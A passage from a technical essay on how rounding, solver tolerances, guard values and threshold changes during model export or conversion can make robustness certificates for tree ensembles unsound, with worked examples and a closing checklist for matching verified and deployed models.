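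A 64-bit total can hold the sum of about four billion such leaves, so overflow isn't a realistic concern. The last two operations can round, but a verifier can repeat them exactly, as it can with the rescaling step in a quantized network.

Silva, a tree verifier by Ranzato and Zanella, also stores leaf values as 32-bit integers, but it converts them to float64 before its analysis. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani noticed this when they compared Silva with VoTE in 2021, and they added the same conversion to VoTE so that both would interpret the models identically. They also checked the model files by translating them into VoTE's format and back, and found no discrepancies. This check can detect altered leaf values but not a difference in the order of addition.

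Floating-point programs can get the same benefit if someone rounds the leaf values once, before verification. Float32 can store every multiple of 2^-20 between −16 and 16 exactly. The earlier ensemble has 100 trees and leaf values up to 0.1. If each leaf value is rounded to the nearest multiple of 2^-20, every partial sum is also a multiple of 2^-20 and is at most about 10 in absolute value, so every addition is exact, whatever the order. Rounding changes each leaf value by at most 2^-21 and the score by at most about 5 × 10^-5.

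This is almost as large as the original rounding bound, but the rounding is now part of the model. The verifier can analyse the altered leaf values exactly, and the deployed program calculates the same scores, so the certificate no longer needs an allowance for summation. This holds only if the altered model is the one deployed and any offset is also a multiple of 2^-20.

Rounding leaf values only to save time doesn't give this guarantee. Mironov made CatBoost faster by storing leaf values in float16 and adding them in float32. On a model with 8,000 trees, no prediction in the test dataset changed class, and no score changed by more than 0.00032. But those measurements cover only that dataset. In the worst case, converting the leaf values and adding them could each cause an error of about 0.0005 times the sum of their absolute values. The conversion error could be larger if some leaf values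 are too small for float16's normal range. A certificate for the original float64 model would need a margin larger than the combined error to cover the faster version.

*FLInt* (2022) runs random forests efficiently by replacing floating-point comparisons with integer operations. This works because the bit patterns of nonnegative floating-point numbers, read as integers, have the same order as the numbers. Negative numbers need a small adjustment because their patterns run in the opposite order. The change improves speed or allows simpler hardware, but it doesn't improve accuracy, since ordinary floating-point comparisons are already exact. To remove rounding from the whole ensemble, the program has to add integers as well.

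## Solver tolerances and guard values in tree ensemble verification

VoTE works through an ensemble's boxes itself. A verifier can instead use a MILP solver, but then the solver's tolerances can affect the result. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) uses such a solver to find the smallest change to an input that changes a tree ensemble's prediction. If that distance is correct, no smaller change alters the prediction, so the same calculation can certify robustness.

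### Variables for comparisons and leaves

The encoding has one variable p for each distinct comparison in the ensemble, which is 1 if the comparison is true and 0 if it is false. Each leaf has a variable l between 0 and 1, which should be 1 if the input reaches that leaf.

Kantchelian and colleagues illustrate this with a single tree that has two features and four leaves. The distances they give imply the following thresholds. The root tests x₀ < 2 (variable p₀). If that is true, the tree tests x₀ < 1 (p₁) and goes to leaf 1 if true and leaf 2 if false. Otherwise it tests x₁ < 1 (p₂) and goes to leaf 3 or leaf 4. The leaf values are −2, 1, −1 and 2. (A caption gives the third as 1, but the constraint on the score uses −1.) The constraints are

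p₁ ≤ p₀
l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ = 1
l₁ + l₂ = p₀ = 1 − (l₃ + l₄)
l₁ ≤ p₁ ≤ 1 − l₂
l₃ ≤ p₂ ≤ 1 − l₄
−2l₁ + l₂ − l₃ + 2l₄ ≥ 0

The first constraint holds because any x₀ below 1 is also below 2. The next four make the leaf variables agree with the comparisons. For example, if p₀ is 1 and p₁ is 0, then l₁, l₃ and l₄ must be 0, so l₂ must be 1. The leaf variables therefore take whole-number values without the solver having to treat them as binary. The last constraint requires a score of at least zero, because the original input has a negative score and the solver is looking for an input in the other class.

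The feature values are not variables. The encoding works out in advance how far each feature must move to reach each interval between thresholds, and attaches those distances to the comparison variables. For the original input (0, 3), the squared Euclidean distance is

4 − 3p₀ − p₁ + 4p₂.

At the original input, p₀ and p₁ are 1 and p₂ is 0, so the distance is 0 and the score is −2. Leaf 2 has a squared distance of 1 and a score of 1, while leaf 4 has a squared distance of 4 and a score of 2. The solver should therefore choose leaf 2, which the input reaches when x₀ rises to 1. To minimize the largest change to any feature instead, the encoding adds a variable b that must be at least as large as every feature's change, and the solver minimizes b.

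The consistency constraints contain no large constants like the U in the ReLU encoding, so only the leaf values and distances can make this problem numerically difficult. But whoever supplies the model chooses the leaf values, and could make them as large as the terms in the 2021 backdoor.

### The guard value

The input x₀ = 1 is the nearest one for which x₀ < 1 is false, but no nearest input makes x₁ < 1 true. If x₁ starts at 3, it can fall to 0.9, 0.99 or 0.999, and the change gets closer to 2 without reaching it. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore move the feature below the threshold by a guard value of 10^-4, which they chose to be about as large as the solver's numerical tolerance.

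This can overstate the safe distance. Suppose a model has one feature, x, and gives one class if x < 0.5 and another otherwise. For the input 0.7, the nearest input with the other class in the encoding is 0.4999, at a distance of 0.2001. A verifier relying on this result would certify a radius of 0.20005. But the input 0.49996 is 0.20004 away and has the other class, so the certificate is false, even if the solver makes no error and the model's program doesn't round.

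The printed formula has a different problem, a sign error. For an input x at or above a threshold τ, it gives the distance as |x − τ − ε|, where ε is the guard value. The chosen point is τ − ε, so the distance should be x − τ + ε. In the example, the printed formula gives 0.1999, the distance to 0.5001, which still has the original class. This error is usually safe for certificates because it makes the distance too small. When x is within ε/2 of the threshold, however, the printed formula overstates the distance too. At x = 0.50002, it gives 0.00008, although lowering x by slightly more than 0.00002 is enough to cross the threshold.

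If distance is the largest change to any feature, the correct formula overstates the safe radius by at most 10^-4. If distance is the sum of the changes, the error can reach 10^-4 for each feature that moves down. The error mattered little to Kantchelian and colleagues, who were looking for attacks and needed an input that actually crossed the threshold. They compared classifiers that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s, and an error of 10^-4 would hardly affect their ranking of those classifiers.

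For certificates, the simplest correction is to set the guard value to zero. The encoding then gives 0.2 in the example, and every radius below 0.2 is safe. The solver no longer returns a usable counterexample, but a certificate doesn't need one. If the input format is known, the verifier can also use the next number the format can store. In float32, the largest number below 0.5 is about 0.49999997, so a nearest input exists.

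The guard also does not matter if no permitted input falls in the gap it leaves. For example, if every threshold lies midway between two neighbouring pixel values in ordinary image files, the nearest pixel values are about 0.002 from each threshold, which is 20 times the guard value.

Some encodings include the feature values as variables, and in these a very small guard can fall within the solver's tolerance and have no effect. *Automating Idealness Proofs for Binary Programs with Application to Rectangle Packing* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in an unrelated use of Gurobi. Reducing a small constant ε made it easier for the solver to return a false solution that its tolerances allowed, so the paper keeps ε relatively large.

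### When the score is close to zero

The tolerance also applies to the constraint on the summed score. With Gurobi's default of 10^-6, the solver can accept a score of −5 × 10^-7 as though it were at least zero.

Suppose leaf 2 in the four-leaf example has that value instead of 1. An input that reaches it keeps its original class, and the nearest real counterexample is at leaf 4, at a distance of 2. The solver can still choose leaf 2 and report a distance of 1. This understates the model's robustness but doesn't produce a false certificate. If leaf 2 has the value +5 × 10^-7, it satisfies the constraint exactly, so the tolerance does not cause the solver to reject it.

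The integrality tolerance has a similar effect. If the solver sets p₁ to 0.99999 and treats it as 1, l₁ can be 0.99999 and l₂ can be 0.00001. The score then combines the values of two leaves, although no single input can reach both. If leaf 1 has value −0.00001 and leaf 2 has value 1, the score is just above zero, and the solver can report a counterexample very close to the original input.

A solution with a score of exactly zero is another false alarm. Kantchelian and colleagues assign the positive class only to scores above zero, but their constraint also accepts zero. Replacing it with "score ≥ 10^-6" would remove some false alarms, but would also exclude real counterexamples with smaller positive scores, so it would be unsafe for issuing certificates.

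These errors are on the safe side only if the solver otherwise works correctly. *Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting* (2026) tested Gurobi 12.0.3 on a set of feasible linear programs, and Gurobi declared all of them infeasible. In a verifier, this kind of error would cause a missed counterexample. The problems were dense and chosen for their numerical difficulty, so the result is weak evidence of how often Gurobi would fail on ordinary tree ensembles.

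A solver that stops early also gives no certificate. Kantchelian and colleagues trained one boosted ensemble to resist attacks, but the solver had not finished after a day, so they reported the best counterexample it had found within an hour. The distance to that counterexample is only an upper bound on the safe distance, which could be much smaller.

The tolerance also doesn't cover rounding when the deployed program adds the leaf values, because the solver may accept a score slightly below zero but doesn't have to, and the program's error can exceed 10^-6. A simple change to the encoding would cover this rounding. For n leaves, the worst-case error is c times the sum of their absolute values, where c is about (n − 1)u. Since each tree contributes one leaf, the verifier can adjust every leaf value v in the score constraint separately. If the original score is negative, it replaces v with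 v + c|v|. If the original score is positive, the constraint requires a score of at most zero, and the verifier uses v − c|v| instead. With 100 trees in float32, a leaf value of 0.1 becomes about 0.1000006 in the first case, and −0.1 becomes about −0.0999994. This change adds no variables and covers every order of addition, with any offset counted as another leaf.

### Counterexamples that did not fool XGBoost

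Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found a mismatch between the verifier's model and the deployed one. They developed RobustTrees, a version of XGBoost that trains trees to resist small changes to their inputs. Its documentation describes an implementation of the Kantchelian encoding that uses Gurobi and handles more than two classes.

The implementation reads a text file exported by XGBoost, in which numbers have at most eight digits. According to the documentation, two thresholds in this file could be less than 10^-8 apart because of floating-point errors in the export. When the thresholds were not rounded further, some counterexamples did not change the output of XGBoost's own predict function, because they crossed a threshold in the exported file by too little to cross it in XGBoost.

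Converting an input to float32 can alone change which branch it takes. Suppose the exported threshold is 0.1 and the verifier returns the input 0.099999999, which is 10^-9 lower. Both round to the same float32 number, about 0.1000000015, so XGBoost evaluates x < 0.1 as false.

Rounding the thresholds first doesn't solve the problem. If they are rounded to six decimal places, the guard value must be below 5 × 10^-7 to avoid mistakes, according to the documentation. Rounding can raise a threshold by up to 5 × 10^-7, so a smaller guard may not take the input past the original threshold. But rounding can also lower the next threshold by the same amount, so a larger guard may take the input past that one too, and when both happen, no guard value works.

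The developers instead wrote a separate predict function that uses the exported file. It can confirm that a counterexample works on the model the solver analysed, but it can't detect differences between that model and the one XGBoost runs.

The failed counterexamples show that the verifier and the deployed program used slightly different models. A failed counterexample makes the model look less robust than it is, so it doesn't show that a certificate was false. A difference in the other direction could hide a real counterexample, for instance if the deployed threshold were slightly closer to the input than the exported one. The documentation reports no such case and doesn't give the number of failed counterexamples.

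### Exact solvers and graph search

SMT solvers, which decide whether a logical formula has a solution, can avoid both guard values and tolerances. *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) writes the two branches of a comparison as A < 5 and A ≥ 5, so every real number belongs to exactly one branch. If the solver runs out of time, the method splits the input region at one of the model's thresholds and tries each part separately. The whole region contains no counterexample if none of its parts does.

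In *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, Kumar (2026) applied the SMT solver Z3 to XGBoost models that predict whether the ground will move sideways in an earthquake. The main models have 100 trees and four features. Because Z3 calculates exactly and XGBoost uses float32, Kumar converted the thresholds and input features to float32 before the analysis. Kumar also ran every counterexample through the actual model and confirmed that the scores agreed exactly.

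This check can't confirm a certificate, though. Z3 adds the leaf values exactly, so XGBoost's rounded score could exceed zero even when Z3 proves that the exact score never does. The adjusted leaf values described above would work here too.

Kumar's proof that stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk, in a model trained with that monotonicity constraint, doesn't need guard values. Comparing two copies of the whole ensemble took 480 seconds, but checking the 100 trees separately took 0.6 seconds in total. The separate checks are enough because if no tree's output falls, their sum can't fall either. This also holds for rounded sums, provided that the program always adds the trees' outputs in the same order, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers.

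An exact MILP solver would remove the tolerance from the Kantchelian encoding, but not the guard value. SCIP's exact mode could suit tree ensembles particularly well. Its usual proofs omit the initial simplification of the problem, but Hojny and colleagues note that a separate method can certify this step if all variables are 0–1 and all data are whole numbers. Verification of a tree ensemble can be written this way if the radius is fixed, the leaf variables are restricted to 0 and 1, and the leaf values are multiplied by a power of two large enough to make them whole numbers.

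*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) verifies tree ensembles with a graph search, which needs no solver. The graph has a point for each leaf whose box overlaps the input region, and two points are connected if their boxes overlap. If every pair of boxes in a set overlaps, all of them share at least one input, so a set of pairwise connected leaves, one from each tree, is a combination that some input can reach. The method finds these sets by comparing box boundaries and then adds each set's leaf values.

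Listing every combination reproduces the program's score, as VoTE does, if it adds in the same format and order. This is too slow for large ensembles, so a faster version combines groups of trees and calculates an upper bound on the score. On a 200-tree MNIST model at a radius of 0.2, the faster version took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about 10 minutes for the MILP. But adding by groups can change the rounding, so the bound needs an allowance for summation error.

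| Method | Threshold comparisons | Verifier's test of the score | Error that can still make a certificate false |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILP with a guard value | Safe distance can be too large | Within a tolerance | Guard value, solver errors, program's rounding |
| Exact MILP with a guard value | Safe distance can be too large | Exact | Guard value, program's rounding |
| SMT over rational numbers | Exact | Exact | Program's rounding |
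| Full graph search | Exact | Rounded | Different number format or order of addition |

All four methods also need the deployed model's exact thresholds and leaf values. If a solver reads a shortened threshold from a file, it will verify a different model from the one deployed, even if its arithmetic is exact.

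## Tree thresholds that change when a model is exported or converted

Exact comparisons keep a certificate sound only if the verifier and the deployed program compare the same feature value with the same threshold. Exporting or converting a model can round its thresholds, and the deployed program may also round the features or rescale them slightly differently from the verifier. Any of these differences can send an input down a different branch.

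### Float32 features and float64 thresholds

Trees in scikit-learn require float32 features but store thresholds in float64, and an input goes left if its feature is at most the threshold (*sklearn/tree/_tree.pyx*). Training normally places each threshold halfway between two neighbouring feature values (*sklearn/tree/_partitioner.pxd*), and this midpoint can need more binary digits than float32 has.

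Converting a scikit-learn regression tree to ONNX can change its thresholds. The first version of ONNX's regression-tree operator stored thresholds only in float32, according to the ONNX documentation, so a converter targeting that version has to round any threshold that float32 can't represent. Suppose a tree splits between neighbouring training values 16,777,218 and 16,777,220, with the threshold at their midpoint, 16,777,219. Float32 can't represent that number, and round-to-nearest moves it up to 16,777,220. An input of 16,777,220 goes right in scikit-learn but left in the converted model.

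In *Float, double with ONNX* (2019), the converter's developer describes finding the mixed comparison only after other explanations for the wrong predictions had failed. The solution is to round every threshold t down to the largest float32 number that doesn't exceed it. A float32 feature is at most t exactly when it is at most that number, so the rounding changes no decision.

*Tricky detail when converting a random forest from scikit-learn into ONNX* compares rounding thresholds to nearest with rounding them down, using 40,000 pairs of features and thresholds, all within 4 × 10^-7 of 1. The converted comparison disagreed with scikit-learn's for 5.75% of the pairs when thresholds were rounded to nearest, and for none when they were rounded down. The features and thresholds are deliberately close together, so 5.75% is not an error rate for real trees.

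Running the converted tree entirely in float64 still gave different results from scikit-learn for about 3% of the pairs, because scikit-learn rounds each feature to float32 before the comparison. All float64 numbers between about 0.99999997 and 1.00000006 round to 1, so they all go left at a threshold of 1. A float64 program that skips this rounding has to raise the threshold to the top of that range to match scikit-learn.

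Rounding the thresholds down is not enough for LightGBM. It stores thresholds in float64, according to *Lightgbm, double, discrepencies*, and can compare them with float64 features. Two float64 feature values on opposite sides of a threshold may round to the same float32 number, and then no float32 threshold can separate them. In a GitHub discussion in February 2025, a maintainer attributed changes in a user's LightGBM predictions after conversion to this mismatch, and expected a newer ONNX operator to fix it.

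The R package tidypredict, which turns tree models into R formulas and database queries, has the opposite mismatch. In an example from its documentation, a model's training data contained the value 6.226, which the model stored as the float32 threshold 6.2259998. The original program rounds an input of 6.226 to the same float32 number, so the input takes the "at most" branch. R keeps the input in float64, where it is larger than the threshold, so it takes the "greater than" branch. A float64 verifier would make the same mistake. It could certify that every input from 6.226 to 6.3 takes the "greater than" branch, although the original program sends 6.226 itself down the "at most" branch.

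### When scaling moves an input across a threshold

ONNX's *Issues when switching to float* shows that a tiny difference can change a model's predictions substantially. The example uses 10,000 artificial data points whose ten features are multiplied by 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, respectively, then truncated to integers. It scales each feature by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, then trains a regression tree of depth 10 on the scaled features. After conversion, predictions on the test data differed from scikit-learn's by up to 191. The largest relative difference was more than four times the original prediction.

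The difference probably came from feature scaling, which scikit-learn did in float64 and ONNX in float32, rather than from the thresholds, which the converter already rounds down. Rounding the scaled features to float32 only in scikit-learn left the difference at 191. When both programs scaled in float64 and then rounded to float32 just before the tree, the largest difference fell to 2 × 10^-5, or 5.7 × 10^-8 in relative terms, which is slightly below float32's unit roundoff. A difference this small is expected if every input reached the right leaf and only the leaf values changed.

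The example was "built to fail", according to its documentation, so a difference of 191 is not typical. The example fails because whole-number features put many inputs almost exactly on a threshold. If the neighbouring training values at a node are 100 and 102, the threshold corresponds to 101, which is an ordinary value for a new input. Gaps like this are common deep in a tree, where few training examples remain. Without rounding, the scaled value of 101 would equal the threshold, so rounding in the last digit determines which branch the input takes.

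For example, suppose a program keeps three significant decimal digits and its scaling step divides by 3. The training values 100 and 102 become 33.3 and 34.0, and the tree stores their midpoint, 33.65, in a longer format. An input of 101 becomes 33.7 and goes right. If the converted program instead multiplies by 1/3, stored as 0.333, 101 becomes 33.6 and goes left. A test on the training data would not reveal the difference, because 100 and 102 still become 33.3 and 34.0.

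ONNX's converter makes this substitution by default. ONNX's *Discrepencies with StandardScaler* tests it on similar whole-number data, again chosen to make the conversion fail, and reports a maximum difference of 322. Dividing in float64 reduced the difference to 3 × 10^-5. This changed both the operation and the format, so the result doesn't show how much of the error came from each.

Prices in cents and ages in whole years can cause the same problem in practice, according to tidypredict's documentation. Continuous measurements with many digits rarely equal a threshold.

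A neural network's Lipschitz constant limits how far such small changes can move its real-arithmetic margin. A tree, by contrast, is discontinuous, so an equally small change can replace one leaf value with another, and the size of that jump doesn't depend on the size of the change. If the change doesn't cross a threshold, the tree's output stays exactly the same.

Conversion errors in tree models are therefore rare but can be large, so the average difference on test data is a poor guide to them. Subtracting a small allowance from the margin doesn't help either. In an ensemble, one wrong branch changes only one tree's contribution, often to the value of a neighbouring leaf. But trees trained on the same data can share a threshold, so several contributions can change at once.

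### Formats in common libraries

The table combines the sources above with the formats for sums described earlier. scikit-learn's *_tree.pxd* shows that version 1.7.2 stored thresholds in float64, as did the development version from July 2026.

| Library or operator | Features | Thresholds | Leaf values | Sum or output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn random forest | float32 | float64 | float64 | float64 |
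| XGBoost | float32 | float32 | float32 | float32 |
| LightGBM | float64 | float64 | float64 | float64 |
| CatBoost | float32 | chosen from float32 data | float64 | float64 |
| ONNX regression trees, version 1 | several formats | float32 | float32 | float32 |
| ONNX regression trees, version 3 | several formats | float32 or float64 | float32 or float64 | float32 |
| ONNX tree ensembles, version 5, in ONNX Runtime | float32 or float64 | same as features | same as features | same as features |

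Version 5 of ai.onnx.ml replaces the older tree operators with TreeEnsemble. According to *Implementation of TreeEnsemble ai.onnx.ml==5*, ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for running ONNX models, uses float64 thresholds for float64 inputs and float32 thresholds otherwise. The ONNX specification also allows float16 thresholds.

This doesn't directly match scikit-learn's mixture of formats, but a converter can still reproduce scikit-learn's decisions by rounding the features to float32, converting them back to float64 (which is exact), and using the float64 operator with the original thresholds.

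### Turning "at most" into "less than"

Some programs send an input left if its feature value is at most the threshold, and others only if it is less than the threshold. The two rules give different results only when the value exactly equals the threshold. This is common with whole-number features, so a verifier that uses the wrong comparison can analyse the wrong leaf.

To translate "at most t" into "less than", the converter replaces t with the smallest number above t that the features' format can store. If the format can store t, NumPy's `nextafter` returns this number. In float32, "at most 101" becomes "less than 101.0000076". No float32 number lies between these two thresholds, so every input takes the same branch as before.

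If the features' format can't store t, the order of the steps matters. For the earlier threshold of 16,777,219, the correct replacement is 16,777,220. A converter that first rounds to nearest gets 16,777,220 and then moves to the next number, 16,777,222, which sends an input of 16,777,220 the wrong way. When float32 can store t, taking the next float64 number and then storing it in float32 is also a mistake, because it rounds back to t.

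Veritas needs this translation for scikit-learn models. The Veritas README shows a scikit-learn forest after conversion, with every comparison written as "less than", but doesn't say whether the converter moves the thresholds. The printed thresholds also have too few digits to show such a change. One appears as 1.01603, and moving it to the next float32 number would change it by only about 10^-7.

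To test whether the converter moves the threshold, one can train a scikit-learn tree with a single split on the values 100 and 102, convert it to Veritas, and evaluate both models at 101. scikit-learn returns the leaf value for 100. If the Veritas model returns the leaf value for 102, the converter has not moved the threshold.

XGBoost already uses "less than", so its models don't need the translation. The verification platform CAISAR also reads them with "less than", according to its source code on OCaml's package site. But CAISAR compares numbers in float64, OCaml's floating-point format, so the features have to be rounded to float32 first to match XGBoost.

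### Certifying a slightly larger radius

The best remedy is to verify the deployed thresholds with the deployed preprocessing. If that isn't possible, the verifier can certify a slightly larger region. Suppose each deployed threshold is within d₁ of the verified one, and each feature reaching the deployed trees is within d₂ of the value the verifier assumes. If distance is the largest change to any feature, a certificate for radius r + d₁ + d₂ covers radius r in the deployed model, provided that the conversion keeps the thresholds in order.

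Any input within r of the original reaches the deployed trees as a slightly different input, x, which is within r + d₂ of the original. The proof depends on finding an input y, within d₁ of x, that takes the same branches in the verified model as x takes in the deployed one. Such a y is within r + d of the original, so the certificate applies to it.

Each feature can be handled separately. Some of a feature's deployed thresholds are below x, and the rest are at least x. Let A be the highest verified threshold corresponding to the first group, and B the lowest corresponding to the second. Then y takes the same branches in the verified model as x does in the deployed model if A < y ≤ B. If one group is empty, y has no limit on that side. No threshold moved by more than d₁, so A < x + d₁ and B ≥ x − d₁. As long as A < B, some number in this range is within d₁ of x. The input format may not be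 able to store y, so the certificate has to cover all real numbers in the larger region.

Any fixed rounding rule may make two thresholds equal but can't reverse their order, whereas unrelated errors can. Suppose thresholds of 1.000 and 1.001 in two trees swap values. An input of 1.0005 is then at most the first threshold and above the second. No input can satisfy both conditions in the verified model, so enlarging the radius doesn't help. A verifier can cover this case by widening every leaf's box by d₁ on each side before checking which boxes overlap.

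The radius usually needs only a tiny increase. For features and thresholds between −1 and 1, rounding both to float32 gives a d of at most about 1.2 × 10^-7, so certifying a radius of 0.1000002 covers 0.1. In float16, d is about 0.001, so the radius must be about 0.101. With n features, the increase is d√n for Euclidean distance and nd for the sum of the changes. The margin still needs a separate allowance for rounding in the leaf values and their sum.

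Scaling can require more. Suppose a float32 program subtracts a mean μ and divides by a standard deviation σ, and let z be the exact scaled value. If float32 can store the original feature exactly, rounding moves the scaled value by at most about

u × (|μ|/σ + 3|z|).

The first term comes from rounding the mean, and the second from rounding the standard deviation and the results of the subtraction and division. For a calendar-year feature with a mean of 2,015 and a standard deviation of 5, the first term is about 400u, so the shift can reach 2.5 × 10^-5 for years within three standard deviations of the mean. Multiplying by a rounded 1/σ instead of dividing by σ can add another u|z|.

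With the larger radius, the verifier certifies fewer inputs when the original region ends exactly at a threshold. If the region runs from 99 to 101 and the threshold is 101, even a tiny increase in the radius makes the verifier check the leaves on both sides.

For whole-number features, removing the scaling step is better. A tree doesn't need it because scaling preserves the order of the values. Float32 can store every multiple of one half up to 8,388,608 exactly, so conversion doesn't change midpoints between whole numbers in that range. An engineer can also replace the threshold 101 with 101.5, which doesn't affect any whole-number input and leaves room for small errors.

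### Checking that the two models agree

Each comparison in a tree has a single switching point, so two tests can prove that two programs agree at a node. If both programs send one storable number left and the next larger one right, they agree on every other value of that feature too. This holds even if a program rounds values or scales them by a positive number, because neither operation reverses the order of two values. Neural networks can't be checked this way, because agreement on a few inputs is little evidence of agreement on the others.

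Someone who wants to rely on a certificate can check the following:

1. **Stored numbers.** Compare the thresholds and leaf values in the two models bit for bit. A text export needs nine significant digits for float32 and 17 for float64, so the eight-digit exports from XGBoost were too short.
2. **Formats.** Record the format of the features, thresholds, leaf values and sums. Treelite, a library for exchanging tree models, has explicit settings for the threshold and leaf formats in its model builder.
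3. **Comparisons.** Check whether each program uses "at most" or "less than", and whether the converter moved the thresholds accordingly.
4. **Missing values and categories.** CAISAR's code for XGBoost sends missing values left, with a note to check whether they can also go right. The development version of scikit-learn can split on sets of categories, for which it stores a threshold of minus infinity. A converter that read only this threshold would send every ordinary input right.
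5. **Preprocessing.** Use the same operations in the same format, or include a bound on the difference in d.
6. **Both sides of every threshold.** For each node, choose an input that reaches it, then set the tested feature to the last storable value that should go left and the first that should go right. If there is a scaling step, a binary search on the original feature can find these two values. Compare which leaf each program reaches, since two leaves can have nearly equal values. tidypredict has a function that compares predictions on a user's own data, but that data may contain nothing close enough to a threshold.
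7. **Ties and sums.** Check that both programs add the leaf values in the same format and order and break ties the same way, or require a margin that covers the differences.

The checks apply to one converted model and one version of the software. Upgrading an ONNX operator from version 1 to version 5 can change the format of every threshold, so a new comparison is needed even if nobody has retrained the model.
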